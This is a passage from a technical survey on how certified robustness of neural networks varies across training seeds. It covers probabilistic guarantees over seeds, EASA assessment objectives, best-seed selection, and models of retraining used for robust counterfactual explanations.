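| FashionMNIST, convolutional | 51.3 | 50.0 to 52.2 | 0.86 |

The last row is the most informative because its mean is near 50%, where a large spread would be easiest to see. Its deviation is 0.86 points, compared with 28.9 for ordinary training on MNIST. The training method may not explain the whole gap, because the experiments also differ in data, architecture, radius and verification method.

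Newer certified training methods vary even less in the available measurements. *CTBENCH* (2024) reports three seeds of MTL-IBP, which combines the IBP loss with a loss on inputs found by an attack. On MNIST, the certified accuracy was 98.31% with a deviation of 0.06 points at $\varepsilon=0.1$, and 93.82% with a deviation of 0.21 points at $\varepsilon=0.3$. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retrained the configurations selected by their search with three seeds each. Three runs give only a rough estimate of each configuration's standard deviation, but the largest was 0.5 points.

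For adversarially trained networks, the repeated-seed results concern accuracy under attack. Adversarial training fits the network to perturbed inputs that an attack finds during training. Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might succeed where the first one failed. The reported deviations are again small:

- *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) gives 0.18 points for standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, over five runs.
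- *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) gives 0.15 points over five runs on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, a data set with 100 classes.
- *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) gives 0.2 to 0.7 points over three runs.
- *Robustifying $\ell_\infty$ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) gives 0.3 to 0.8 points over four runs on CIFAR-10.

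None of these results includes a certified fraction, which could still differ greatly between seeds if some of the networks were harder to verify than others.

For randomised smoothing, *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) compares average certified radii over five seeds. The standard deviation was at most about 0.4% of the mean on MNIST, and between 0.5% and 4% on CIFAR-10. An average radius has no cut-off, so it does not magnify small differences as a certified fraction can.

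These measurements weaken the case against the 11 papers. Two of them introduced CROWN-IBP and SABR, certified training methods that Kaulen and colleagues retrained. Le and Cao list improvements of 9.85 points for CROWN-IBP and 7.26 for SABR. If each run has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the seed alone is very unlikely to produce gains that large, though it could more easily produce a gain of 1 point.

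Single-seed results can also be too high on average, because researchers often choose settings by how well they perform with one seed. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, the seed used for tuning gave the best result of all ten on both MNIST networks. On the fully connected one, it gave 74%, compared with a mean of 70.7%. Kaulen and colleagues warn that "lucky" configurations can enter their results because the search trains each configuration only once. Whether researchers can legitimately keep the best of several seeds depends on what the guarantee is meant to cover.

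Tuning may be a better reason than the seed to doubt some published comparisons. For CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=2/255$, Kaulen and colleagues found settings that raised certified accuracy from 57.11% to 60.94% and ordinary accuracy from 67.60% to 76.33%. They tuned on the test set, as is common in the field, and found that this inflates results. Even so, the gain in certified accuracy is more than seven times the largest deviation they observed between seeds.

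## What does a probabilistic guarantee over seeds say that a deterministic one does not?

Unlike a certificate, a probabilistic guarantee over seeds covers networks that nobody has trained yet, but it allows some runs to fail.

### Five claims about robustness

Fix an input $x^*$ and a radius $\varepsilon$. Let $R(\theta)$ stand for "the network with weights $\theta$ is locally robust at $x^*$". Let $C(\theta)$ be that network's certified fraction on a fixed list of test inputs, with a fixed verifier and time limit. The pipeline turns a random state $S$ into weights $\theta_S$. At least five different claims are then possible:

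| Claim | Formula |
|---|---|
| One named network is robust | $R(\theta_0)$ |
| Every network the pipeline can produce is robust | $R(\theta_s)$ for every possible $s$ |
| The next network is robust with probability at least $1-\delta$ | $\Pr_S[R(\theta_S)]\ge 1-\delta$ |
| The next network has a certified fraction of at least $a$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ | $\Pr_S[C(\theta_S)\ge a]\ge 1-\delta$ |
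| The mean certified fraction is at least $\mu$ | $\mathbb{E}_S[C(\theta_S)]\ge\mu$ |

The claim about one named network and the claim about every network are both deterministic. A single bad seed refutes the claim about every network, however many other seeds are good. Proving that claim therefore requires a property that training cannot undo, such as an architectural limit on how fast the scores can change.

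The other three claims can hold even if some seeds are bad. Each concerns a number describing the pipeline whose exact value is unknown, and checking a sample of trained networks can bound that value only at some confidence level. The confidence level is a second probability, taken over the draw of the sample rather than over the seed of the next run.

A network trained from a new seed can have a high probability of being robust at each input but a low probability of being robust at all of them. Suppose the probability is 99% at each of 100 test inputs. If every network fails at exactly one input, no network is robust at all 100. If instead the same 1% of networks fail at every input, the other 99% are robust at all 100. In both cases, a network is robust at 99% of the inputs on average.

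### What the mean can hide

Consider two invented pipelines. Pipeline A always produces a network with a certified fraction of 80%. Pipeline B produces one with 95% in four runs out of five and one with 20% in the fifth. Its mean is

$$0.8\times 95\%+0.2\times 20\%=80\%,$$

the same as for pipeline A. A developer who will train once and needs at least 75% can rely on A, but has a one-in-five chance of failure with B. If the developer needs 90%, A always fails and B succeeds four times out of five. The better pipeline depends on the threshold $a$, which does not appear in a claim about the mean.

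A mean does put some limit on bad runs, because a certified fraction cannot exceed 100%. Markov's inequality, applied to the shortfall $1-C$, gives

$$\Pr_S[C(\theta_S)\ge a]\ \ge\ \frac{\mu-a}{1-a}\qquad\text{for } a<\mu .$$

This limit is weak. The ten ordinarily trained MNIST networks of Le and Cao had a mean certified fraction of 54.3% at $\varepsilon=0.007$. Even if that were the pipeline's exact mean, we could conclude only that at least 39% of runs reach a certified fraction of 25%. Conversely, if at least a share $1-\delta$ of runs reach $a$, the mean is at least $a(1-\delta)$.

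### Why the order of the quantifiers matters

In the claim $\Pr_S[R(\theta_S)]\ge 1-\delta$, the probability over seeds applies to the whole statement of local robustness, which is that *every* input in the ball gets the same label. Swapping the two quantifiers gives the much weaker claim that, at every fixed input in the ball, most networks give the right label.

An example with one-dimensional inputs shows how far apart the two claims can be. Let the ball run from 0 to 10, so that $x^*=5$ and $\varepsilon=5$. Suppose that a pipeline produces one of ten networks, each with probability 10%. Network $k$ has the following margin in favour of class A, where $c_k=k-0.5$:

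$$m_k(x)=1-40\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-c_k+0.05)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-c_k)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-c_k-0.05)\big].$$

The bracket is zero except within 0.05 of $c_k$, where it forms a peak of height 0.05. The margin is therefore 1 outside that interval and dips to −1 at $c_k$. The ten dips are at 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5, and they do not overlap. All ten networks label $x^*$ as A.

At any fixed input, at most one of the ten networks gives the wrong label, so a network drawn at random is right with probability at least 90%. But every network has a dip somewhere in the ball, so none is robust:

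$$\min_{x}\ \Pr_S\big[f_S(x)\text{ gives A}\big]=0.9,\qquad \Pr_S\big[\text{for every }x,\ f_S(x)\text{ gives A}\big]=0 .$$

With 1,000 networks and narrower dips, the share of networks that answer A at each fixed input would rise to 99.9%, but the share that answer A throughout the ball would still be zero. So no pointwise probability below 100% guarantees that even one network is robust. However, if 95% of networks answer A throughout the ball, then at least 95% answer A at each fixed input.

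The two orders correspond to attackers with different information. In the example, an attacker who has to choose an altered input before the developer trains the network does best to choose the centre of one of the dips, which succeeds with probability 10%. An attacker who sees the trained weights can find the dip and always succeeds. A certificate protects against this second attacker, and so does the claim $\Pr_S[R(\theta_S)]\ge 1-\delta$ in all but a fraction $\delta$ of training runs.

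Many real attackers fall between these cases, because they cannot see the weights but can try more than once. If the same network stays in use, trying all ten centres is certain to find the dip. If each input fools the next network with probability at most $\delta$, then $k$ inputs chosen in advance include a successful one with probability at most $k\delta$, so the pointwise claim weakens as the number of tries grows. The claim also requires the seed to be secret, since an attacker who knows the seed, code and data can train a nearly identical network and study that.

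### Certificates whose probability concerns something else

Several published methods give probabilistic guarantees for a fixed network. The probability is over inputs, perturbations or noise, so the guarantees do not cover a retrained network.

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *PROVEN*, replace the attacker with random noise of a known distribution, such as sensor noise. Their method starts from a linear lower bound $g(x)$ on the margin, which many worst-case verifiers compute anyway. Wherever $g$ is positive, the margin is positive too, so for a randomly perturbed input $X$

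$$\Pr_X[m(X)>0]\ \ge\ \Pr_X[g(X)>0].$$

The right-hand side is much easier to calculate or bound, because $g(X)$ is just a weighted sum of random numbers.

For example, the first network in the hand proof had margin $2+2h_1-h_2$ for inputs between 0 and 8. Combining the valid bounds $h_1\ge x-3$ and $h_2\le 0.75x$ gives the lower bound $g(x)=1.25x-4$ on this margin. Because $g(x)$ is −4 at $x=0$, it can't prove that the label stays A for every input. But it is positive above 3.2, which is 60% of the range. If the noise makes every input between 0 and 8 equally likely, the label stays A with probability at least 60%. The true probability is 100%, as the split into cases showed.

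By requiring a probability of 99.99% instead of certainty, Weng and colleagues could certify radii around 1.8 and 3.5 times as large as those from the worst-case verifiers CROWN and CNN-Cert. The guarantee is weaker because the remaining 0.01% may contain adversarial inputs, which an attacker would look for. It is still useful where noise is the main concern, because Weng and colleagues found that random perturbations alone could cause error rates of up to 100% on some MNIST and CIFAR networks.

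*Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) compares six measures of robustness, all for a fixed model. One requires that the share of adversarial examples among an input's neighbours stay below a tolerance. A finite sample of neighbours cannot establish this with certainty, so practical versions add a second probability for the chance that the sample is misleading. Mu and Lim complain that the result is hard to interpret. Guarantees over seeds also involve two probabilities when they rely on a sample of networks.

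In other work, the random element is the input itself. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, draw inputs from the data distribution and measure how far each one is from the nearest input with a different label. They also record the network's confidence in each prediction. Let $\rho_f(X)$ be the distance for a random input $X$ and $\mathrm{conf}_f(X)$ the confidence. If a large enough sample contains no input with confidence at least $\kappa$ and distance below $r$, they conclude that

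$$\Pr_X\big[\rho_f(X)<r\ \big|\ \mathrm{conf}_f(X)\ge\kappa\big]<\alpha$$

for a chosen tolerance $\alpha$. This conclusion is correct with a stated probability over the sample of inputs, provided that confident predictions are common enough in the sample. It also depends on the method of measuring distances, because an attack can overestimate them.

Blohm and colleagues stress that the required number of inputs does not depend on the learning algorithm, which means that the same number is enough for any network. The guarantee itself does not carry over to a network retrained from a different seed, because both $\rho_f$ and $\mathrm{conf}_f$ change and the developer has to measure them again.

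Randomised smoothing makes random noise part of the classifier, which changes the prediction rule, as Weng and colleagues note. The guarantee covers every perturbation within the certified radius, including one chosen by an attacker. Its probability is the chance that the finite sample of noisy copies did not lead to a wrong guarantee, with the underlying network held fixed.

In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso suggest that networks need probabilistic correctness properties partly because learning algorithms are stochastic. But the probability they propose is over inputs, and random training does not make the behaviour of a trained network random, because the network is fixed once training ends. Their stronger reason is that a failure that occurs only at very unlikely inputs may be acceptable in practice.

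Someone could average over both seeds and inputs and report, say, that 98% of all network-input pairs are robust. That figure would be a mean, so it could hide bad runs, as before.

### Who needs which guarantee?

Someone who deploys one fixed network needs certificates for that network. Even if 99% of networks from the pipeline are robust at $x^*$, that figure is irrelevant to the deployed network once a verifier has found a proof or a counterexample for it. The probability is useful earlier, when the developer plans how many networks to train. If a share $p$ of runs meets the requirement, the developer will need $1/p$ runs on average to get a suitable network, which is 1.25 runs at $p=80\%$ but 20 at $p=5\%$.

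Using a probabilistic guarantee instead of verifying the deployed network rarely saves compute, because establishing the guarantee by sampling requires verifying many other networks of the same size.

A probabilistic guarantee over seeds becomes more useful if a team retrains on a schedule. At Le and Cao's time limit, verifying 100 inputs can take more than eight hours per network and radius. A team that retrained every hour could not verify each new network on one machine like theirs, but it could check a batch of networks once and use the result for later runs.

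Small failure probabilities accumulate over repeated training. If each run independently fails with probability 5%, the chance that 52 weekly runs all succeed is $0.95^{52}\approx 7\%$. To have a 95% chance of a year without failures, the team needs a failure probability of about 0.1% per run. It could instead verify each new network and retrain once if the first attempt fails, which leaves a 0.25% chance each week that both attempts fail. If both failed, it could keep the previous week's network. Every network in use would then have a certificate, and the probability over seeds would affect only how often the team misses a weekly update.

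Scheduled retraining usually includes new data. A guarantee for the old training set does not cover this change, because the data set is part of the pipeline $\mathcal{P}$. The team could treat the data set as random and move it into $S$. It would then need to assume that future data sets come from the same distribution as those used to train the checked networks, which may not hold if the environment changes.

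A comparison of two training methods is a claim about pipelines, so certificates for one network per method are not enough. The right summary depends on how people will use the method. Users who can train only one network need to know how likely it is to reach their threshold, while users who can train ten and keep one care about the best of the ten. If researchers publish the result for every seed, readers can estimate either figure, or the mean.

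### What an assessor of a training process can ask for

An assessor may have to judge the training process as well as the network it produced. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats the two separately in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, as the aviation news site AIN (2024) reported.

Two objectives in Issue 02 concern the trained model. Under LM-12, the applicant should verify the model's stability when its input fluctuates, and under LM-13, its robustness in adverse conditions, including adversarial test cases. EASA calls formal methods promising for LM-13 but notes that they currently appear limited to local evaluations. Certificates for the deployed network are this kind of local evidence.

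In Objective LM-11, which concerns the process, EASA asks for "an analysis on the stability of the learning algorithms". The accompanying text mainly discusses changes to the training data, such as replaced examples or labelling errors, but applicants may also consider other sources of instability, including random initialisation. A bound on $\Pr_S[C(\theta_S)\ge a]$ would directly address instability from random initialisation. But EASA doesn't require applicants to consider this source, and it sets no minimum probability or number of seeds.

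Objective LM-07-SL calls for evidence that the training process is reproducible. Read strictly, this means that the same seed must give the same network again. A developer can largely achieve this by fixing the seed and the order of operations, but that would not show how networks trained from other seeds perform. The objective could also mean that repeated training must give networks that perform similarly. EASA seems to intend this broader reading, since it advises applicants to avoid model families with high variance "in order to ensure reproducibility".

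In Objective LM-04, EASA also asks for another kind of probabilistic guarantee, generalisation bounds, which limit the gap between a model's error during development and its error in operation. According to the concept paper, the probability in such a bound is over possible data sets of a fixed size. A generalisation bound for average error does not limit how much local robustness varies between seeds, so it cannot replace the analysis under LM-11.

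These objectives may change. EASA (2026) opened Proposed Issue 03 for comment until August 12, 2026, and has proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act.

### Choosing the best seed

If certified robustness varies so much between seeds, a developer could train ten networks, verify them all and deploy the best. The chosen network's certificates remain valid because they depend only on its weights. If the verifier proved robustness at 90 of the 100 test inputs, the certified fraction on those inputs is still exactly 90%.

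However, the 90% is a biased estimate for the pipeline. If each network's certified fraction were uniformly distributed between 0 and 100%, roughly the spread that Le and Cao found on MNIST, the mean would be 50%, but the best of ten networks would average $10/11\approx 91\%$. Reporting only the best network would overstate the mean by about 41 percentage points on average.

The 90% can also overestimate the chosen network's own performance on new inputs, because the test inputs may have been easy for that network. The developer can correct this bias by choosing the network on one set of inputs and reporting its certified fraction on another. This does not correct the bias in the estimate for the pipeline, because the chosen network is still unusually good.

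Le and Cao anticipate the defence that verification concerns a specific model, and they object to it. They argue that picking the best seed is unsound because it treats the seed as a setting to tune after validation. EASA similarly warns that returning to earlier training steps after a poor test result may invalidate the test set.

This objection is right about estimates, but it does not affect the proofs. A developer can also meet it by being explicit about the procedure. "Train ten networks, verify them and keep the best" is itself a pipeline, whose random state consists of ten seeds. If a single run reaches the threshold $a$ with probability 20%, the best of ten reaches it with probability

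$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 89\%.$$

The 89% figure is valid for the larger pipeline, which requires ten times as much training and verification. A fair comparison would also give a competing method ten runs.

Le and Cao's other main argument is that a good model should perform well because it has learned the structure of the underlying problem. If changing only the seed improves performance hugely, they see little reason to believe that the model has learned this structure. This matters because a deployed network will mostly receive inputs without a computed certificate. The developer has to infer robustness on those inputs from the tested ones, and that inference is weaker if the good result was luck.

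But some seeds may lead to a function that is smoother over most of the input space, so a large spread between seeds does not show that the best network was merely lucky on the test inputs. The strong correlation between test halves on MNIST is evidence of such a difference between seeds. The evidence from Mars Frost is less clear, so a developer who selects a seed there has more reason to check the chosen network on fresh inputs.

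## How is the variation between seeds modelled?

Nobody can train a network from every possible seed, so researchers replace the unknown distribution of trained networks with a model that is easier to calculate with. They may assume that retraining changes either the weights or the outputs only a little, or they may use the exact distribution that networks approach as they get wider. A proof based on any of these models applies to real retraining only if the model describes the variation between seeds accurately.

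Much of the work on weights and outputs comes from research on counterfactual explanations. For example, a counterfactual explanation might show a rejected loan applicant a changed application that the network would have approved. If the bank retrains its network while the applicant makes those changes, the new network may still reject the changed application. The researchers therefore ask whether another network gives the same label at one input, which is easier to answer than whether it is locally robust over a whole ball.

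### A box of weights around the trained network

Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, assume that every weight of the new network lies within a fixed distance $r$ of the same weight in the old one:

$$|\theta'_i-\theta_i|\le r\quad\text{for every }i.$$

Interval methods replace each weight $\theta_i$ with the interval from $\theta_i-r$ to $\theta_i+r$ and bound the range of outputs that these intervals allow at one input. If the whole range lies on the correct side of the decision threshold, every network with weights in these intervals gives the desired label at that input, so the guarantee is deterministic.

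The network in the hand proof shows how small a useful box can be. It had $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-3)$, $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$, $s_A=2h_1+2$ and $s_B=h_2$. Let every weight and constant move by up to $r$, including the zero weights on missing connections. At $x^*=4$, the worst case makes the first unit as small as possible and the second as large as possible, so $h_1=1-5r$ and $h_2=2+5r$. The margin of class A is then

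$$(2-2r)(1-5r)-(1+2r)(2+5r)+(2-2r)=2-23r .$$

Label A is therefore certain at this input for $r$ below $2/23\approx 0.087$. Requiring certainty for every $x$ between 0 and 8 lowers the limit to about 0.072. The invented network from another seed, which had the same loss but was not robust, differs from this one by 2 in its most changed weights. This is about 28 times the lower limit, so a box small enough to guarantee the label does not cover that network.

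### Swapping hidden units

Networks that compute the same function can also have weights that are far apart. Swapping the two hidden units of the hand-verified network, along with their connections, leaves every score unchanged. But it also swaps the weight of 2 between the first unit and class A with a zero, so the largest difference between the two lists of weights is 2. The reordered network is exactly as robust as the original, but it lies as far outside the box as the network that isn't robust.

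Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. This property is called permutation symmetry. A hidden layer with $n$ units has $n!$ orderings, so a network with two hidden layers of 128 units has $(128!)^2$, or about $10^{431}$, equivalent arrangements of its weights. The random initial weights largely determine which arrangement training reaches. ReLU networks also have a scaling symmetry, so multiplying all the weights into a unit by 1,000 and dividing the weights out of it by 1,000 leaves the function unchanged.

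A larger ball of weights would not help. If two seeds have weight vectors of the same length $\ell$ at right angles, as independent high-dimensional random vectors nearly are, they are $\sqrt2\,\ell$ apart. A Euclidean ball around the first that reaches the second also contains the network whose weights are all zero, which is only $\ell$ away. That network gives every class a score of zero, so no positive lower bound on the margin can hold throughout the ball. Training may reduce the angle between the two vectors, but the argument works for any angle of at least 60 degrees.

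### Low loss between two seeds

The distance between the weights of networks trained from different seeds would shrink if we could first put their hidden units in a common order. The relevant research is on linear mode connectivity, where the loss stays low all along the straight line between two trained networks' weights.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained pairs of networks from the same initial weights with different random data orders, then measured the error along the straight line between their final weights. For a small MNIST network, the error did not rise noticeably along this line. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, it rose unless the two copies shared roughly the first 3% of training.

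Networks with different initial weights share no training. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (2021), Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues conjectured that the rise in loss between such networks comes mostly from the different order of their units. In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa reordered the units of one network, layer by layer, to align its weights as closely as possible with those of another. After this weight matching, they found almost no rise in loss between independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 when the networks were wide enough.

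These results suggest that different seeds lead to more similar solutions than their raw weights indicate. They do not rescue the weight box, however, because a low average loss along one line does not bound the margin throughout a box. The two small invented networks show that even a perfectly flat line can lose robustness. Their units are already in the better order, since swapping them would raise the largest weight difference from 2 to 4. At a fraction $q$ of the way from the first network to the second, the margin is

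$$m_q(x)=2+(2+2q)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-3+2q)-(1+2q)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2+2q).$$

For $x\le 0$ this equals 2, and for $x\ge 3$ it equals $x-2$, whatever $q$ is. If no training example lies between 0 and 3, the loss is constant along the whole line. But at $x=3-2q$ the margin is $1-2q$, so the guarantee on the interval from 0 to 8 fails once $q\ge 1/2$.

### How well do weight boxes describe retraining?

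A box is a more natural model of fine-tuning, because fine-tuning starts from the existing weights. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned small networks on new data, the largest weight change ranged from almost zero to about 0.3, depending on the data set and how much new data they used. A developer could measure such changes over past updates and choose $r$ accordingly.

For complete retraining, Jiang and colleagues accept that the weight distance can be arbitrarily large, so they choose $r$ by trial. They generate explanations that are robust for a small $r$, test them on ten retrained networks, and increase $r$ until every explanation in a validation set remains valid. The resulting values were much smaller than those from fine-tuning and corresponded to an update on only about 2% of the new data. Chosen this way, $r$ sets how far an explanation should lie from the decision boundary and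 no longer limits how far the weights move.

Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, measured the mismatch directly. They certified explanations for one network and then trained a second on twice as much data:

| Data set | Certified weight change $r$ | Largest change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.11 | 0.27 |
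| Air pollution (no2) | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Small business loans | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Credit | 0.05 | 1.28 |

On every data set, all 50 explanations remained valid even though the retrained network lay outside the certified box, where the proofs do not apply. A likely reason is that remaining valid in the worst case, even within a small box, requires a fairly large margin, and that margin was enough for the changes that occurred.

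Marzari and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a box contains two networks that give different labels to the same input is NP-complete. They therefore sample networks from the box by adding random noise to the weights. If all $n$ sampled networks give the desired label, then with confidence $1-R^n$, at least a share $R$ of the networks in the box do too. For $R=99.5\%$ and 99.9% confidence, this requires about 1,378 networks and little compute, because none needs training.

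But the 99.5% is a share of the box's volume, so it is a probability over uniform noise. Training adjusts many weights together to reduce the loss, and these changes may affect the output far more than independent noise of the same size. On the Credit data, three of 50 explanations that had passed the sampled test failed after retraining. The retrained network was again outside the box, so these failures are consistent with the theorem, but they show that the stated percentage does not give the failure rate for retraining.

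### A distribution over outputs

Permutation symmetry stops being a problem if we compare outputs instead of weights. Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, do this for two-class networks whose output is a number between 0 and 1, with a decision threshold of 0.5. Let $m$ be the original network and $M$ the random network that retraining produces. They define a naturally-occurring model change by the following conditions:

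- The retrained networks average to the original one, so $\mathbb{E}[M(x)]=m(x)$ at every input $x$.
- One Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how fast the output of any of these networks can change.
- The variance of $M(x)$ is small wherever $x$ resembles real data.

To assess an input $x$, they draw $k$ points $x_1,\dots,x_k$ around it from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each direction. They then calculate a quantity called stability:

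$$R(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(m(x_i)-L\|x-x_i\|\big).$$

Stability is high if the original network gives high outputs throughout the neighbourhood. Under one further condition, explained below, Hamman and colleagues prove that for a slack $t$

$$\Pr\big[M(x)\ge R(x)-t\big]\ \ge\ 1-\exp\!\left(\frac{-kt^2}{32L^2\sigma^2}\right).$$

If $R(x)-t$ is at least 0.5, the retrained network probably accepts $x$. We could extend this to a ball of Euclidean radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$ by requiring $R(x)-t\ge 0.5+L\varepsilon$, provided $L$ is large enough that no future network's output can fall by more than $L\varepsilon$ within the ball.

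The proof uses the Lipschitz constant to bound $M(x)$ from below by the average of $M(x_i)-L\|x-x_i\|$, then replaces $M(x_i)$ with $m(x_i)$. This replacement introduces an error equal to the average difference between the two networks at the sampled points, which is zero in expectation because the retrained networks average to $m$.

The further condition concerns this difference. For every possible retrained network, the expected difference from the original over the Gaussian neighbourhood must be less than some $b$, and $t$ must exceed $2b$. This means that no seed may move the neighbourhood average by $b$ or more. The exponential term therefore covers only the chance that the $k$ sampled points were unrepresentative. It approaches zero as $k$ grows, although evaluating the *original* network at more points cannot make bad seeds rarer. With unlimited sampling, the conditions imply a deterministic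 bound for every retrained network:

$$M(x)\ >\ \mathbb{E}\big[m(X)\big]-L\,\mathbb{E}\|x-X\|-b,$$

where $X$ is a point from the Gaussian neighbourhood. All the uncertainty about the seed is in the assumption that such a $b$ exists and is small.

The Lipschitz penalty is also severe. The experiments use $k=1000$ and $\sigma=0.1$, and one data set has 21 features, each scaled to between 0 and 1, so the average distance $\|x-X\|$ is about 0.45. If $L=1$ and $t=0.05$, the exponential term is only 0.0004. But even if the original network output 1 at every sampled point, $R(x)-t$ would be just under 0.5, so the theorem could not guarantee acceptance. For practical use, Hamman and colleagues replace $L\|x-x_i\|$ with $|m(x)-m(x_i)|$, but acknowledge that this relaxed measure does not have the same guarantee.

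### Do retrained networks average to the original?

If the original network came from the same pipeline as the retrained ones, it is itself only one random draw. Let $\bar f(x)$ be the average output over all seeds and $\nu_x$ the variance. The original network's expected squared distance from that average is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(m(x)-\bar f(x))^2\big]=\nu_x,$$

exactly the variance between seeds. So $m(x)$ typically differs from $\bar f(x)$ by about one standard deviation, and the averaging condition can hold for every choice of original network only if the seed has no effect at all.

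For example, suppose outputs at $x$ follow a bell curve with mean 0.45 and standard deviation 0.1, and the original network gives 0.55. If we treat 0.55 as the mean, we expect 69% of retrained networks to accept $x$, but the true share is 31%.

Searching for an explanation makes this error systematic, because the search looks for the closest input that one network accepts. This favours inputs where that network gives a higher output than most networks trained from other seeds.

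Hamman and colleagues' own experiments support this. For each data set, including HELOC (applications for home equity credit) and CTG (recordings of fetal heart rates), they trained 50 further networks that differed from the original only in their seed. They tested the nearest counterfactual explanations and versions that their T-Rex:I algorithm had moved until the relaxed stability measure reached a chosen threshold.

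| Data set | Nearest: still valid (%) | T-Rex:I: still valid (%) | Nearest: distance | T-Rex:I: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 13.5 | 98.5 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| German Credit | 26.6 | 99.2 | 0.48 | 1.20 |
| CTG | 19.7 | 100 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

The original network gives every nearest explanation an output of at least 0.5. If the retrained networks' outputs were spread symmetrically around that value, at least half of those networks would accept the explanation. On HELOC, only 13.5% did. The average output could still be 0.5, but the rejecting networks would have to average at least 0.42 even if every accepting network gave an output of 1.

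These figures use Euclidean distance. When Hamman and colleagues instead measured distance as the sum of the changes to all features, the shares were 38.8%, 58.8% and 74.6%, so the size of the bias depends on how the search chooses its inputs. Marzari and colleagues also rejected the hypothesis of equal averages for most of the explanations they tested, but they randomly perturbed one network's weights, so their test is not evidence about retraining.

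The T-Rex:I results show that the relaxed stability measure is a useful heuristic. They don't test the theorem, because the experiments use a measure without the theorem's guarantee and a threshold chosen to give high validity. The improvement also had a drawback, since the explanations moved 2.5 to 5 times as far from the original inputs. In a further experiment on HELOC, Hamman and colleagues changed the seed and also removed 1% of the training data. The share of nearest explanations that remained valid was still 13.5%, which suggests that the seed alone caused most of the failures.

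### Measuring the difference directly

Xu and Wu (2024), in *Generally-Occurring Model Change for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, drop the averaging condition. They take the root-mean-square difference between $m$ and $M$ over the data distribution, and they assume that its expected value is at most $D$. They also assume that large values are as rare as for a bell curve with standard deviation $v$, and that one Lipschitz constant covers every network. For any $t$ and $\ell$ above zero, they prove that

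$$M(x)\ \ge\ R(x)-t-\kappa\,(D+\ell v)$$

with probability at least $1-2e^{-kt^2/2}-e^{-\ell^2/2}$. The term $e^{-\ell^2/2}$ is the chance of an unusually different retrained network. Taking more sample points doesn't reduce it, so this theorem keeps the randomness of retraining separate from the randomness of sampling.

The factor $\kappa$ is needed because the theorem draws a local conclusion from an average over all data. If the sample points come from a region that contains a share $p$ of the data, and follow the data distribution within it, then $\kappa=1/\sqrt p$. For example, with $D=0.03$, $v=0.01$ and $\ell=3$ (which allows a 1.1% chance of an unusual network), the theorem subtracts 0.12 for a region with a quarter of the data and 0.6 for a region with 1% of the data. Subtracting 0.6 leaves at most 0.4, which can't guarantee acceptance. A larger subtraction for smaller regions is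 unavoidable without further assumptions, because two networks can agree almost everywhere and still differ greatly in a small region.

The theorem also requires the sample points to follow a distribution that has a density with respect to the distribution of the real data. Gaussian noise around an image does not meet this requirement if real images lie on a thin surface in the space of pixel values.

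Xu and Wu report no experiments. Their worked application replaces a few training examples but keeps the initial weights fixed, so it does not show what $D$ and $v$ would be for new seeds. A developer would have to estimate both from retrained networks. Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on Their Robustness to Model Change*, argue that assumed model shifts may be hard to guarantee in practice. They base their guarantee directly on a sample of retrained networks.

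### The limit of very wide networks

*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent* (Lee, Xiao et al., 2019) derives the distribution of outputs over seeds for very wide networks from the architecture, the training data and the training rule. As the layers widen, each weight needs to change less to fit the data. In the limit of infinite width, the output changes during training as if it were a linear function of the weights.

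The covariance $K(x,x')$ and the neural tangent kernel $\Theta(x,x')$ determine the result. At random initialisation, the outputs of wide networks follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance $K$. The kernel $\Theta$ measures how much a training step on $x'$ changes the output at $x$. In the infinite-width limit, $\Theta$ is the same for every seed and stays constant during training.

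Let $X$ be the training inputs, $y$ their labels (1 or −1) and $f_0$ the random function before training. Training to convergence with squared loss and small steps gives

$$f(x)=a(x)\,y+\big[f_0(x)-a(x)\,f_0(X)\big],\qquad a(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}.$$

Only the bracket depends on the seed. It is the part of the initial function that training did not remove. At a training input the bracket is zero, so all seeds agree there. Elsewhere they can differ, because $f_0(x)$ is only partly predictable from the initial outputs at the training inputs. The trained outputs are therefore Gaussian with mean $\mu(x)=a(x)\,y$ and covariance

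$$C(x,x')=K(x,x')-a(x)K(X,x')-K(x,X)a(x')^{\top}+a(x)K(X,X)a(x')^{\top}.$$

If the correct label is 1, the share of seeds that give the right sign at $x$ is $\Phi\big(\mu(x)/\sqrt{C(x,x)}\big)$.

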